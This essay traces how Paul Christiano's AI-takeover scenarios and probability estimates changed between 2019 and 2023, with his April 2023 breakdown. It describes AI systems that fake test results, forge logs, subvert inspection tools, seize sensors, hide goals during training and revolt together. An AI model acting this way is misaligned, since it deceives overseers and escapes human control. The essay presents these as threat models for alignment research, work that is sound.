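# How Paul Christiano revised his estimates and mechanisms of AI catastrophe after 2022

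## The 2019 failure story and how its author clarified it by 2021

Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, the field that works on building AI systems that try to do what people want. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard method for training chatbots, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. For years he has also described how AI could go catastrophically wrong and roughly estimated the chance that it will. He set out his earlier position in a March 2019 essay and clarified it up to the end of 2021. Since 2022 he has revised both the descriptions and the estimates.

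Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its behaviour. The system tries things, each attempt gets a number called the reward, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour received a high one. A few lines of code can supply the reward for a board game, but nobody can write such code for "a helpful answer". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people therefore judge samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. The predicted judgement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

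Christiano's figures do not all refer to the same bad outcome, so the terms need to be distinguished. Extinction risk is the risk that humans die out. Existential risk is broader and includes any irreversible damage to humanity's future, whether or not people die. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values decide what happens in the world, and people cannot stop them. A takeover need not be sudden or kill anyone.

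### Part I: getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano pictured AI in wide use across the economy, with problems building up over years. He thought failure would probably not fit the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. But if takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, were fast enough, he expected something closer to the stereotype, with the same basic problems playing out inside one laboratory. He did not claim that any of these ideas were new.

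Part I of the essay contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him figure out whether he *should*. A persuader can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. A helper can't, because success depends on whether Alice's election leads to the kind of society Bob wants, which no one can quickly measure. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it would be good for Bob. Machine learning can search through a vast number of strategies, which helps greatly with winning votes but much less with this kind of thinking. Measurable goals were already easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones, and Christiano claims that AI widens the gap.

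Policing is one of Christiano's examples. A police force wants to prevent crime, but it can only measure reported crime, complaints and how safe residents say they feel. For a while, these numbers track actual safety well enough. But a powerful search for ways to improve the numbers will eventually find ways that don't reduce crime. The force hides information about its failures, suppresses complaints and gives residents a false sense of security, and in the end it coerces and manipulates them. Christiano expected something similar elsewhere. Companies would serve profit, laws would only seem to address real problems, and advisers would convince investors that their money was having an impact.

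In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper," people at first notice the problem, improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses. But as the world gets more complicated, human reasoning can no longer guide these repairs directly. They too come to depend on trial and error, which requires something to measure, so the repairs end up serving a proxy of their own. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really do get richer for a while, informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, and there may be no identifiable turning point. Eventually, people lose any real ability to influence where society is heading.

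### Part II: systems that seek influence

The second half of the essay concerns what training might produce by accident. Training searches through an enormous number of policies, which are rules for turning situations into actions and are usually far too complicated to write down, and keeps those that score well. If the search finds a policy that understands the world in detail and seeks influence, for whatever further end, that policy will score well too, because scoring well gets a system deployed and trusted. Selecting by score therefore doesn't favor an honest policy over this one. Behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later is now called deceptive alignment.

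Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the designers intended is much more specific, so influence-seekers may be more common among the possible policies. But training changes a policy in small steps, so a system might settle into doing roughly the right thing while it is still too simple for influence-seeking to improve its score. He did not find this fully reassuring, because once a system is sophisticated enough, a little more influence-seeking would raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. He concluded that it was very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost always even if people tried hard to prevent it.

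Influence-seeking behavior is also hard to remove once it appears, because if people give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Any check depends on the checker knowing more than the system it inspects. Once AI systems outthink people, the checkers have to be AI systems too, and they are open to the same pressure.

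In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a bang," influence-seeking systems make themselves useful for a long time. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company takes the money and runs, or a law-enforcement system resists attempts to decommission it. If people deal well with the small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into a serious response. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack, society reaches the point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. All the influence-seekers now have more to gain from their position after a collapse than from good behaviour before it. Some systems go wrong and the shock grows, which pushes others outside the conditions of their training so that they fail as well, and frightened people make matters worse. Unlike an ordinary breakdown, this one leaves behind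 a set of capable influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot remove.

Christiano also described a version without a sudden catastrophe. In it, armies and bureaucracies automate until control over them depends on systems that no leader fully understands. One day a military commander gives an order and nothing happens, and by then it may be too late to regain control.

### Robot armies and narrow tools

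Readers thought the story was gentler than Christiano intended. On the forum LessWrong, Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, objected that the phrasing systematically misled people into thinking the scenarios contained no robot armies. He cited a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews described the first scenario as human irrelevance and took "influence" to mean social influence, like a founder's over investors. Shulman argued that in either scenario AI systems would end up controlling or creating the military power and dispossessing humanity by force.

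Christiano conceded much of this. He replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by "influence", but he could see that the word didn't suggest it. He also accepted that he and his readers had miscommunicated about the end state, and that his phrase about obvious destruction was an understatement. His one objection was that he expected failure to come before any robot army could beat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than a clean war. He added that emphasizing the army might make unity look like a solution when it only buys time. Shulman answered that AI ends up controlling the means of coercion in either case, and that readers should know this.

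Christiano did not expect the AI in Part I to start by killing people if the only problem were choosing the right goal. People could train a system to do whatever leads to videos that they rate as acceptable, and the videos would still look fine when things had already gone irretrievably wrong. He associated the worry about an AI killing everyone with systems that acquire their own goals in training, a distinction later readers have often missed. But he also conceded that Part I was "misleading" about timing. It describes the last period in which people could have acted, which might seem brief to an onlooker, and a robot takeover would follow within about a year. Shulman doubted that such in-between states would last, because he thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the remaining problems and people without it would lose everything.

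A second misreading was that Part I is about narrow tools with no plans of their own, which companies tune to crude metrics until the side effects add up to disaster. One author based a detailed critique on this reading. The author argued that extortion, or hiding a police force's failures from every survey, takes general reasoning and long-term planning, so a system that could do it would be a misaligned agent rather than a narrow tool. Christiano answered that he had never meant to draw this distinction. The systems in Part I do understand the world, and "trial and error" refers to people picking systems by their measurable results because they cannot see how the systems work. He was agnostic about whether the systems would pursue the measured objective or some unrelated value left by training, and thought it mattered little. The author added a note to the critique saying that this reading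 did not seem to be what Christiano intended, and no longer fully endorsed that part.

Part of the critique held up. Most real tasks take months or years to show results, so developers will train systems on short tasks and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones. Christiano agreed that the key question was why a preference for the measurable should carry over too, and that his essay had glossed over it. He could think of several ways a system that plans well over a hundred days would also plan well over ten thousand, and in most of them the short-term goals would carry over as well. He called the matter a wide-open empirical question.

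### How oversight fails in the 2021 story

Shulman had also asked about the cameras. A system that people reward for good-looking videos has an obvious incentive to tamper with the camera, as Christiano had written elsewhere. Christiano replied in 2019 that most routes to a corrupted sensor pass through intermediate stages that a weaker AI could recognise, so this kind of failure would come late. In April 2021 he published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which describes how it might happen anyway. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the training objective is the right one, and "inner" alignment concerns whether the system pursues that objective. The story assumes that the inner problem turns out to be surprisingly small.

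The story opens in an economic boom. Machine learning runs factories, shipping and finance, and helps the US defence department decide which drones to buy. People soon cannot judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so they go by results. Some systems cause accidents, as when an automated financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city when they can corrupt the communications out of it and make everything look fine. Each accident has a sound remedy. An adviser gets a heavy penalty if the fraud comes to light, even a year later, so such systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as fraud. Satellites and other indicators back up the communications links, and people audit the auditors.

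None of these remedies helps anyone understand what the machines are doing. Over the years, AI systems build the sensors, lay the cables and keep the accounts, and they aim to prevent any report of trouble from appearing. To learn whether a factory makes widgets or weapons, people must ask another AI system. Watchdog systems do real good for a time, but a model trained to find alarming stories can always find one, and eventually nobody can tell the real alarms from the false ones. When this apparatus finally breaks down, no report shows it. Machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, permanently replace the incoming data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who would intervene.

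For a long middle period, people could still shut everything down. But no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can forecast that outcome well. People are also living in beautiful new houses and cannot easily say what the harm is.

In Christiano's story, alignment is harder than he expected, society copes better, and things turn out worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He also doubted that society would be so competent, and sketched a messier family of stories in which AI commits widespread fraud and theft and the machinery for correcting it collapses much earlier. Three weeks later, in *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, someone asked him why it would have happened if AI did drive humanity extinct. His best guess resembled the April story without its sophistication. In this version,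 developers do not follow best practice, and the systems' long-range predictions miss the risk of a general collapse. There is no elaborate operation to seize the sensors, and the watchdogs give fairly good arguments that things are bad. The remaining problems are fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond intelligently.

This failure is less exotic than the one in the published story and arguably more worrying, because it does not depend on anything incomprehensible.

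### Why nobody can take the work back

Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, pointed out that Part I of the 2019 essay does not have AI directly causing extinction, so it describes an existential risk only if the bad state is locked in, and that Christiano had not made clear why it would be. Clarke proposed five mechanisms, the first three of which explain why society would be slow to respond. Competition pushes each company or government to deploy systems that all of them would be better off restraining, those who profit lobby against restraint, and people can honestly disagree about whether there is a problem while every easily measured number is rising. The other two explain why the bad state would be permanent. Society becomes unable to function without the systems, and the systems themselves resist any repair. Clarke compared this to the British colonisation of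 New Zealand, where each Māori chief needed guns, trade made people better off at first, and confiscation and conflict came afterwards.

Christiano gave his own answer in December 2021, when Daniel Filan asked him in an interview for the podcast AXRP why people could not simply take back the work they had delegated. His two reasons come close to Clarke's dependency and opposition. First, if AI is by far the most efficient way of getting things done, there is nobody else to hand the work to, and it would be very hard to coordinate a collective decision to do without AI. Second, by the time people are sure that things have gone badly, the AI systems may be able to stop them. He imagined 10 billion humans alongside 100 billion human-level AI systems, and compared the systems to employees. Employees who embezzle a little money are a manageable problem, but if they outnumber everyone else ten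 to one, they can take over the process for replacing them.

In the interview, Christiano also gave his clearest account of why warnings would not lead to a correction. A worker who cares only about getting a good performance review can be very useful for years. If the worker fakes figures to look good this week, the employer can start scoring the week by how it looks a month later, and the faking stops. The same remedy works again at a year, and at five. So every observed failure has a fix that demonstrably works, and any remaining danger lies beyond the longest period anyone has tested. Coordination makes the failure fatal. If AI systems do all the work and all the checking, and every one of them wants a good review, their best outcome is to give themselves perfect reviews forever, either by keeping people permanently unaware or by taking away their control of the scoring. A critic of the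 whole arrangement would have no simple demand to make, and would in effect be advising developers to be scared and give up something valuable. Christiano expected them to reply that somebody else would then do it worse.

Christiano told Filan that by default AI would be running most of the important militaries, which partly answers Shulman's complaint. But he still mostly pictured a gradual loss of control. He compared humanity to a very rich man whose instructions to his subordinates never have any effect, and who can never find out whom to hold responsible. He thought violent conflict would follow if people resisted strongly, but he did not expect them to resist very much.

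### The estimates before 2022

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he put alignment at "10% doominess". The interviewers asked what that meant. It meant that the future is 10% worse in expectation than it would otherwise be, because of failure to align AI. That is an expected loss, which one gets by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the share of the future's value it destroys, and adding up:

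expected loss = Σ (probability of a failure × share of value lost in it)

The figure was an expected loss, so a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half would both count as 10%. It covered only the case in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't trying to, which left out most of what people worry about as AI risk.

He reached such a low number by counting several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that may rescue a player. There might be no real problem, though he put the odds that a non-trivial one existed at about two to one. If there was a problem, ordinary effort might handle it, researchers might solve it in theory beforehand, or people might decline to build machines that would destroy everything they value. Finally, even unaligned AI might not be very bad, though he said this possibility contributed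 little to his low estimate.

By December 2021 Christiano's estimate was 10% to 20%, again as an expected loss, and he confirmed when Filan asked that it was unconditional. He put the loss close to 100% if people failed at alignment as completely as possible.

His view may have darkened between the two interviews. In the 2021 question-and-answer session, he said that the response to COVID had been a significant negative update for him. He had given moderate odds to society showing exceptional competence once a problem was costing a fortune and had everyone's attention, but the response fell short of that. He now put more weight on slow catastrophes in which everyone sees the problem and raises the alarm, and correspondingly more on catastrophe overall. But he had also told AI Impacts that he made up the 10%, that he would give different numbers if asked again, and that his views varied more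 from day to day than they really changed, so a move from 10% to "10% or 20%" is well within that noise.

He also gave some ordinary probabilities in 2021. He thought there was about a 50% chance that anyone could develop an algorithm that should, on paper, align powerful systems, and that most people around him were more pessimistic. He gave perhaps a 25% chance to a takeoff so fast that a one-year doubling of the economy starts before a four-year doubling has finished. He told Filan that the chance of AI that makes most of what humans do much, much faster was 5% to 10% within ten years, 25% within twenty and 50% within forty. None of these is a probability of takeover or extinction, and the expected losses cannot be converted into one without knowing how bad he thought the average failure would be. The April 2023 percentages, which are probabilities of events, therefore have no direct predecessor.

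Christiano said in 2019 what sort of evidence would change his mind. He wanted to see whether AI systems would behave nicely to win trust and betray it later, despite modest efforts to prevent that. He also wanted to see how strangely models behave when they generalise beyond their training, and whether they pick up knowledge that simple overseers lack and exploit it to produce results that are actually bad.

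## How training on human feedback changed the account of misalignment, 2022 to early 2023

In June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Christiano published a long list of his agreements and disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had just argued that humanity was very likely to lose control of AI and die. The agreements are bleaker than the 2019 essay might suggest. Christiano thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that this was much likelier than people destroying themselves with a dangerous physical technology. He doubted that there would be a clear warning. He thought informed people would probably still disagree about the danger when AI systems already posed a meaningful risk every year, and that the world might respond uselessly even if they agreed. He also saw a good chance of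 an abrupt AI coup that people would have little opportunity to resist. On the question Shulman had raised, he guessed that AI would go from only doing research to controlling armed robots everywhere in less than a year.

They disagreed about how such a coup would come about. Yudkowsky often pictured a single system that invents an extraordinary technology and kills everyone after one failure. Christiano thought that by the time an AI could do this, less capable systems would already have overpowered people in more mundane ways or transformed research. He also doubted that an AI would hide its abilities until it could win, because developers constantly train for impressive results, which weeds out systems that hold back. He expected people to see slightly less impressive feats first. This is not an argument against deceptive alignment, since a system can display its abilities while hiding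 its goals. He expected AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get gradually better at it without crossing any special threshold.

The disagreement most relevant to what he wrote next was about experiments. Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right the first time they build something that could take over, but he argued that they could learn about it beforehand. Researchers can create small versions of the failures they fear and test remedies. But nothing forces a company to do this, since it can build and sell the next system without solving the problem.

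### What human feedback fixes

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with human feedback, at the end of November. Two weeks later, Christiano wrote a short post to distinguish alignment, his own subject, from what people were now arguing about. He used alignment to mean whether a system tries to do what its designer wants, and ChatGPT fell short of that in a small way. It made up facts, and when a user challenged one, it would often justify itself rather than admit a mistake. Christiano was glad to see people apply alignment techniques to such faults, because this let researchers test their ideas on real problems. He was particularly interested in training systems to be honest, which he expected to become harder and more important once people could no longer check what the systems told them.

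Christiano worried that if companies used these techniques to make extremely conservative and inoffensive chatbots, and presented them as alignment's great success, people who found the chatbots frustrating might turn against alignment altogether. As an alignment researcher, he took no position on whether a chatbot should discuss sex or politics. The one decision he wanted to press on developers was not to build and deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the "total risk" of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%, the same range as in 2021, but did not say whether he now meant a probability or, as before, an expected loss.

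In a friendly reply, *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper accepted the point about a backlash but rejected the general idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on nearer-term problems. Christiano's defence of RLHF, which he published six weeks after his post, is closer to Casper's view than the exchange suggests.

Christiano made that defence in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), which explains why he worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 and why he still stood behind the work. In his view, the simplest plausible plan for alignment is for people, perhaps with help from AI, to rate actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train the system to take the actions they rate highly. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive for this to work at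 all, so they had little interest in what would go wrong once it did. He wanted to get the basic version running so that people would start working on its deeper flaws.

RLHF fixes faults that a judge can see. A model trained only on internet text may ignore an instruction or insult the user, but it will soon do so less often if judges mark such answers down. RLHF does much less about bad answers that look fine, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate. Judges also cannot easily use behaviour in training to estimate the chance of a treacherous turn. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly, then acts too fast for anyone to correct it. Christiano did not know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed human society. The order matters a great deal, because if the transformation came first, AI systems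 would already be doing much of the alignment research.

His preferred fix was to give the judges AI assistants. In a written discussion in December 2022, a more pessimistic researcher tested this idea with a thought experiment. The judges and their assistant can assess plans that play out within a day, so the planning AI learns not to propose bad ones. Then the planner becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something that will go wrong much later, and the judges approve it. Christiano objected that this story skipped the decisive step, though he did not call it wrong. Something must have taught the planner to think years ahead, and he asked why it would not also improve the assistant, since both could be parts of one network and learn from the same data.

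That is a reasonable question, and his opponent did not offer a mechanism that convinced him. But the reply only helps if the assistant's answers convey the information in the network. Christiano said his own research focused on this problem, in which the planner implicitly represents what a plan will do but the assistant does not use that information when it answers a question.

Some critics thought RLHF was harmful because a model that has learned to avoid anything that looks bad gives researchers fewer symptoms to study. Christiano answered that researchers could still train models without RLHF. They could also train models with a deliberately weak judge and have a stronger one check the results, which would produce realistic cases of a system misleading its overseer. He added that without RLHF, companies would hide the same faults with cruder methods. Christiano also thought the claim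 that models which only imitate human text are safer was probably false for models of equal usefulness, but he was unsure and thought that only experiments could settle it.

Christiano took most seriously the objection that training on human evaluations can never work for powerful systems, so practising the early steps achieves little. He agreed that this would be a strong argument if true, but replied that most of the reasons for believing it apply only above human level, and nobody knows how far above. The argument also depends on deceptive alignment emerging despite simple countermeasures, which he called "a completely open empirical question". He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but did not justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. Researchers might also still improve RLHF fundamentally.

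### Whether it sped AI up

RLHF also makes chatbots more useful and more profitable, which draws investment into AI and may bring dangerous systems sooner. Christiano thought this effect was small, because training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well and somebody would certainly have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He also disliked the idea of slowing AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. Any delay would be partly lost later, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. He would much rather the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since cheap ones would leave room for a sudden jump in spending.

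Christiano's wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the hundred people who most accelerated AI, though not one of the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

A critic in the comments found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which he thought differed from GPT-3 almost only in its use of RLHF. He estimated that RLHF had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's reception to other factors: it was a conversational assistant for ordinary users, it was easy to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained on sample dialogues would have had much the same reception. The critic doubted that anyone could have written dialogues good enough to control such a system in detail, or to stop it from saying controversial things.

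Part of the dispute was over how to count total investment in AI. The critic put it at $200–500 billion a year, which made his $10 billion 2–5% of the total, and Christiano accepted this. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected more of the money to go directly towards the most capable systems. Both estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, so neither man was claiming that RLHF alone had such an effect.

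The critic later pointed to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been hostile to its users. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and the critic thought the result was commercially unviable. If the guess was right, Sydney is evidence against Christiano's claim that the alternatives work nearly as well, though other differences between the two products could explain the result.

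Christiano had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and to methods that break a hard question into easier ones. He had expected these to show interesting results with fairly small language models, but he conceded that he had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent the meantime on ideas that work at a smaller scale. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

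### Seeking reward and deceiving the trainer

Training on human judgements can produce two quite different kinds of dangerous system. Christiano described both in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to a research workshop on 26 February 2023.

One danger grows out of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in ways its designers did not intend. Suppose an AI system writes code, which a person then runs and scores. The system can flatter the person, or guess which simple tests they will run and make those tests give false results so that the code looks good. If the person waits to see how the code performs in use, the system can write false logs. If the person connects to the machine to investigate, the system can replace the program that handles the connection so that the inspection reveals nothing. Developers add each of these checks because something got past an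 earlier one. In the most extreme case, the AI systems together disempower humanity, and wanting to go back and change a score no longer makes any difference.

Developers will punish the hacking they discover, but this may not be enough. In an invented example, honest work gets an average reward of 0.7, while faked work gets 1 if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does. If the chance of being noticed is *p*, faking gets 1 − *p* on average, which is more than honest work gets whenever *p* is below 0.3. The developers then improve their checks until *p* is 0.9 for every trick they know. Faking now gets only 0.1, and training removes it. But training could have produced either a system that never fakes or one that fakes only when *p* is below 0.3. Both systems do honest work on all the jobs that the developers can check well, and both get an average reward of 0.7 there.

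Christiano called this a fork in the road and did not know which way training would go. He also reasoned that once a system understands that people will respond to bad behaviour with stricter checks, any misbehaviour short of takeover works against its own aims. He therefore thought it fairly likely that people would not see hacking progress steadily from flattery towards takeover. They might see some crude attempts, followed by good behaviour that was consistent with either outcome of training.

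Training might instead leave the same code-writing system with a goal unrelated to human approval. Survival and paper clips were among Christiano's examples. The system would not value a high score in itself, but it may understand that a low one will lead the training procedure to alter it, perhaps including the part that holds the goal. In this case, called deceptive alignment, the system writes good code and earns its 0.7 to get through training unchanged, then waits until it can take over.

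An experimenter could try to distinguish a reward-seeking system from a deceptively aligned one by leaving the score unguarded. A system that wants reward right now should tamper with it. Christiano remarked that if AI systems simply loved to control their own reward for thirty seconds, people would see "great localized failures" and learn a lot from them. A deceptively aligned system has no such desire, and it has a reason not to tamper. But a reward-seeker that cares about its final, corrected score might also refrain if it expects somebody to check later, so tampering is much more informative than refraining.

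In the December discussion, Christiano said researchers could "almost certainly" study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance and measure whether their remedies worked. He gave a better than even chance that they could do the same for deceptive alignment, assuming it turns out to be a real problem. He also described a result he thought would convince the leading AI companies. In it, an overseer corrects an AI that tries to cheat, so the AI behaves well. Researchers then make the AI more capable, and once it can incapacitate the overseer, it does so, without any failed attempts first.

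Such a demonstration might still achieve little. People might accept it but find no fix, and the world might pause briefly and then move on. Deceptive alignment might arise without ever appearing in the laboratory. Or researchers might train away the behaviour against human overseers, and it might reappear only in systems that exceed human ability. A reader later asked Christiano how he would judge whether GPT-4 could kill everyone. He said that the main reassurance was its lack of ability, and that with a more capable model he would next look for abrupt shifts to new kinds of reward hacking. The same kind of evidence became central to his argument in 2026.

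At the Alignment Research Center, Christiano hoped to detect both kinds of system with one method. The centre's writing from late 2022 uses the example of a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and an AI that predicts what they will show. The AI normally predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, but it could predict the same picture because somebody is going to tamper with the cameras. Researchers would therefore try to explain, from the model's internal workings, why it predicts a diamond in ordinary cases, and raise an alarm when it predicts one for a different reason.

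A reward-seeker that tampers with the cameras should set off the alarm, because the good-looking result has an abnormal cause. A deceptively aligned system should set it off when it acts against its overseers, if what causes its actions then did not cause them in training. Neither case requires identifying the system's goals. This was a research plan, however, and the deceptive system looks like the harder case. It already calculated in training whether to behave, so that calculation is part of the normal explanation for its actions, and the alarm would have to go off when the same calculation gives a different answer.

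### A world that few people understand

In the February talk, Christiano also thought the danger was most likely to arise in a world where very few humans still understand the most important domains. Much as in his 2021 story, AI systems in this world would run the factories and the trading and fight any war, and people working in these areas would depend on AI to tell them what is going on. He accepted that a single AI might instead scheme against a world that people otherwise run and understand.

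He did not think this was bad in itself. Most people already live among things they do not understand, and he said he would be baffled by the inside of an Amazon warehouse. He compared his view of a data centre to a biologist's view of an organism. He can see that it recovers from damage and has some sense of what it is for, but he does not really know how it works. It would be new, however, for no human anywhere to know the details.

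Because of this ignorance, people train AI by its results, which can reward a corrupted measurement, and they leave most of the checking to other AI systems. Christiano had already described both effects in 2019. By the time AI does most of the checking, the systems could take over if they all tried to. Christiano said this is also true in his optimistic futures, but there people wait until they have good reason to trust the systems before depending on them so completely. He thought that if every deep-learning system in the world had turned on humanity at once in early 2023, people would probably have been fine.

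One misbehaving system is seldom a problem in such a world, because others will oppose it or report it. The danger is that many fail together. If developers have trained all the most capable systems the same way, those systems may share a flaw, and each will behave well as long as acting alone means defeat. Christiano compared this to a coup. In an invented example, a hundred systems run a country's infrastructure, and any sixty of them could seize control. A system that expects only a handful of others to revolt will stay loyal, but one that expects eighty to revolt will join them. Universal loyalty and universal revolt can therefore both be stable.

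As in the 2019 essay, a war or some other shock can push the systems from loyalty to revolt. In the invented case, the shock might reduce the sixty to fifteen. After that, a few odd failures could persuade other systems that human control is ending, and each system that joins the revolt makes others more likely to join. The systems might also signal to one another directly. A smaller shock is enough when a joint takeover would be easier.

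An audience member asked whether AI might first take over somewhere smaller, such as North Korea. Christiano said he would be surprised if a whole country fell first. He expected plenty of lesser incidents, such as an AI wrecking the server it runs on, but he thought developers would probably respond by training the systems not to do that. This training might teach a system that bad behaviour has to be bigger to succeed. He also did not expect a shocking incident to stop anyone. If a chatbot threatened to murder a user's family, he would have loved to see people give up on language models, but he did not think they would. In the December discussion, he had guessed that worrying but subtle evidence would lead to three to six months of delay, and that his typical bad scenario would include one to two years of delay.

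He called the talk's conclusions fairly plausible outcomes, with probabilities in the "tens of percent". That range is too vague to count as an estimate of the probability of takeover, and it could refer to either the failures in training or the final catastrophe.

The 2023 talk appears to merge the two parts of Christiano's 2019 essay, though he did not compare the talk with the essay. It is set in the world of Part I and ends as Part II does, with a war and a spreading loss of control. In 2019, the systems that caused this ending had learned to seek influence as an accident of training. In 2023, a system that has learned exactly what its training rewards can also cause it, because taking over is the most secure way to protect its score. Christiano had already imagined machines seizing the sensors in his 2021 story, but it seems new that he presented reward-seeking and deceptive alignment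 side by side as causes of the same coordinated revolt, and thought that having both made the danger more plausible than either would alone.

The slow ending of Part I does not appear in the talk. Its absence is only weak evidence that he had come to doubt it, because he meant to explain takeover and had less than half an hour.

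## The April 2023 estimates of AI takeover

In February, Christiano had said only "tens of percent". On 27 April 2023, he posted a short list of separate probabilities on LessWrong. He explained that people often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and that this question has many versions with different answers. In the comments, he said he had decided to post the list after seeing some people misinterpret a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast.

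He did not name the podcast, but the dates suggest it was *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), an interview on Bankless, a show that mostly covers cryptocurrency. Bankless released it to subscribers on 22 April and to everyone two days later. In it, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at perhaps 10–20%. He also thought the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level might be as high as 50-50. Fortune quoted both remarks on 3 May in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023).

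The lower figure is easily mistaken for his whole estimate. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman told the podcast's subscribers that Christiano saw a 10–20% chance of AI misalignment leading to a catastrophe for the human race, but did not mention the higher figure. In March, before the podcast, the essay *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* had listed "10–20%" for Christiano beside other people's numbers, a comparison that is valid only if all the numbers refer to the same event. One commenter on the April post, who put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's number for this was closer to 20% than to 50%.

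Christiano said the confusion arose because people tend to miss two distinctions. One is between extinction risk and the broader category of existential risk. The other is between dying because of AI and dying from something else that faster change brings about soon after AI arrives.

### The breakdown

He gave three totals and divided each into parts. "Powerful AI" here means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

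| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of an AI takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% AI takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other irreversible mistakes |

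The 15% figure appears twice, for different outcomes. The first row gives the probability that AI systems built by humans take over, including anything that happens before human intellectual work is basically obsolete. The last row gives the probability that people ruin their future in some way that involves neither a takeover nor mass death.

Each row adds up:

15% + 7% = 22%

11% + 9% = 20%

22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

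The three totals overlap, so their sum of 88% is not meaningful. It counts every takeover at least twice, and a takeover that soon kills most people three times. Dividing the future into five outcomes that do not overlap avoids this. There is an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people within the ten years, an 11% chance of a takeover that does not, a 9% chance of mass death without a takeover, and a 15% chance of some other irreversible mistake. The remaining 54% covers futures that people have not irreversibly damaged.

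The podcast figures fit this breakdown quite well. The 11% for deadly takeovers falls within his spoken range of 10–20%, and 46% is close to 50-50. Christiano therefore seems to be explaining in the post what he had meant on the podcast, and there is no sign that he changed his mind in the five days between them. Hoffman's version would be roughly right for takeover alone, but 10–20% is less than half of Christiano's total of 46% for irreversible damage. Of those 46 percentage points, 24 involve no takeover.

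The breakdown can also be used to check whether he had become more pessimistic since 2021. The 10–20% that he gave Filan was an expected loss, so the comparable figure for 2023 is 22% multiplied by the share of the future's value that an average takeover destroys. The result is about 10% if that share is 45%, and about 20% if it is 91%. The new figure therefore falls within the old range for almost any share between a half and nine tenths. The same check does not work for the 46%, because it includes wars and other mistakes unrelated to failing to align AI.

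In a December 2022 post, he gave a "total risk" of 10–20%. He was probably thinking only of misaligned AI, which was the subject of the post. If the figure instead covered every kind of irreversible damage, his estimate more than doubled in four months.

### How many people survive a takeover

Christiano's estimates imply that at least half of all takeovers kill most people. The 11% is half of the 22%, but as one reader noticed, it covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no deadline. Asked about this, Christiano said that nearly all of the takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views were not precise enough to separate the two. But a takeover within ten years could still lead to deaths after that. AI systems might take over in the eighth year, for example, and leave people alone for another decade before killing them or letting them die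 out. If such late deaths had a probability of 3%, as the reader supposed, takeovers that kill most people would come to 14%, or 64% of all takeovers.

Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half. He said the probability of most humans dying was fairly close to his estimate of the average share of humanity that would die. The two numbers match if AI tends to kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

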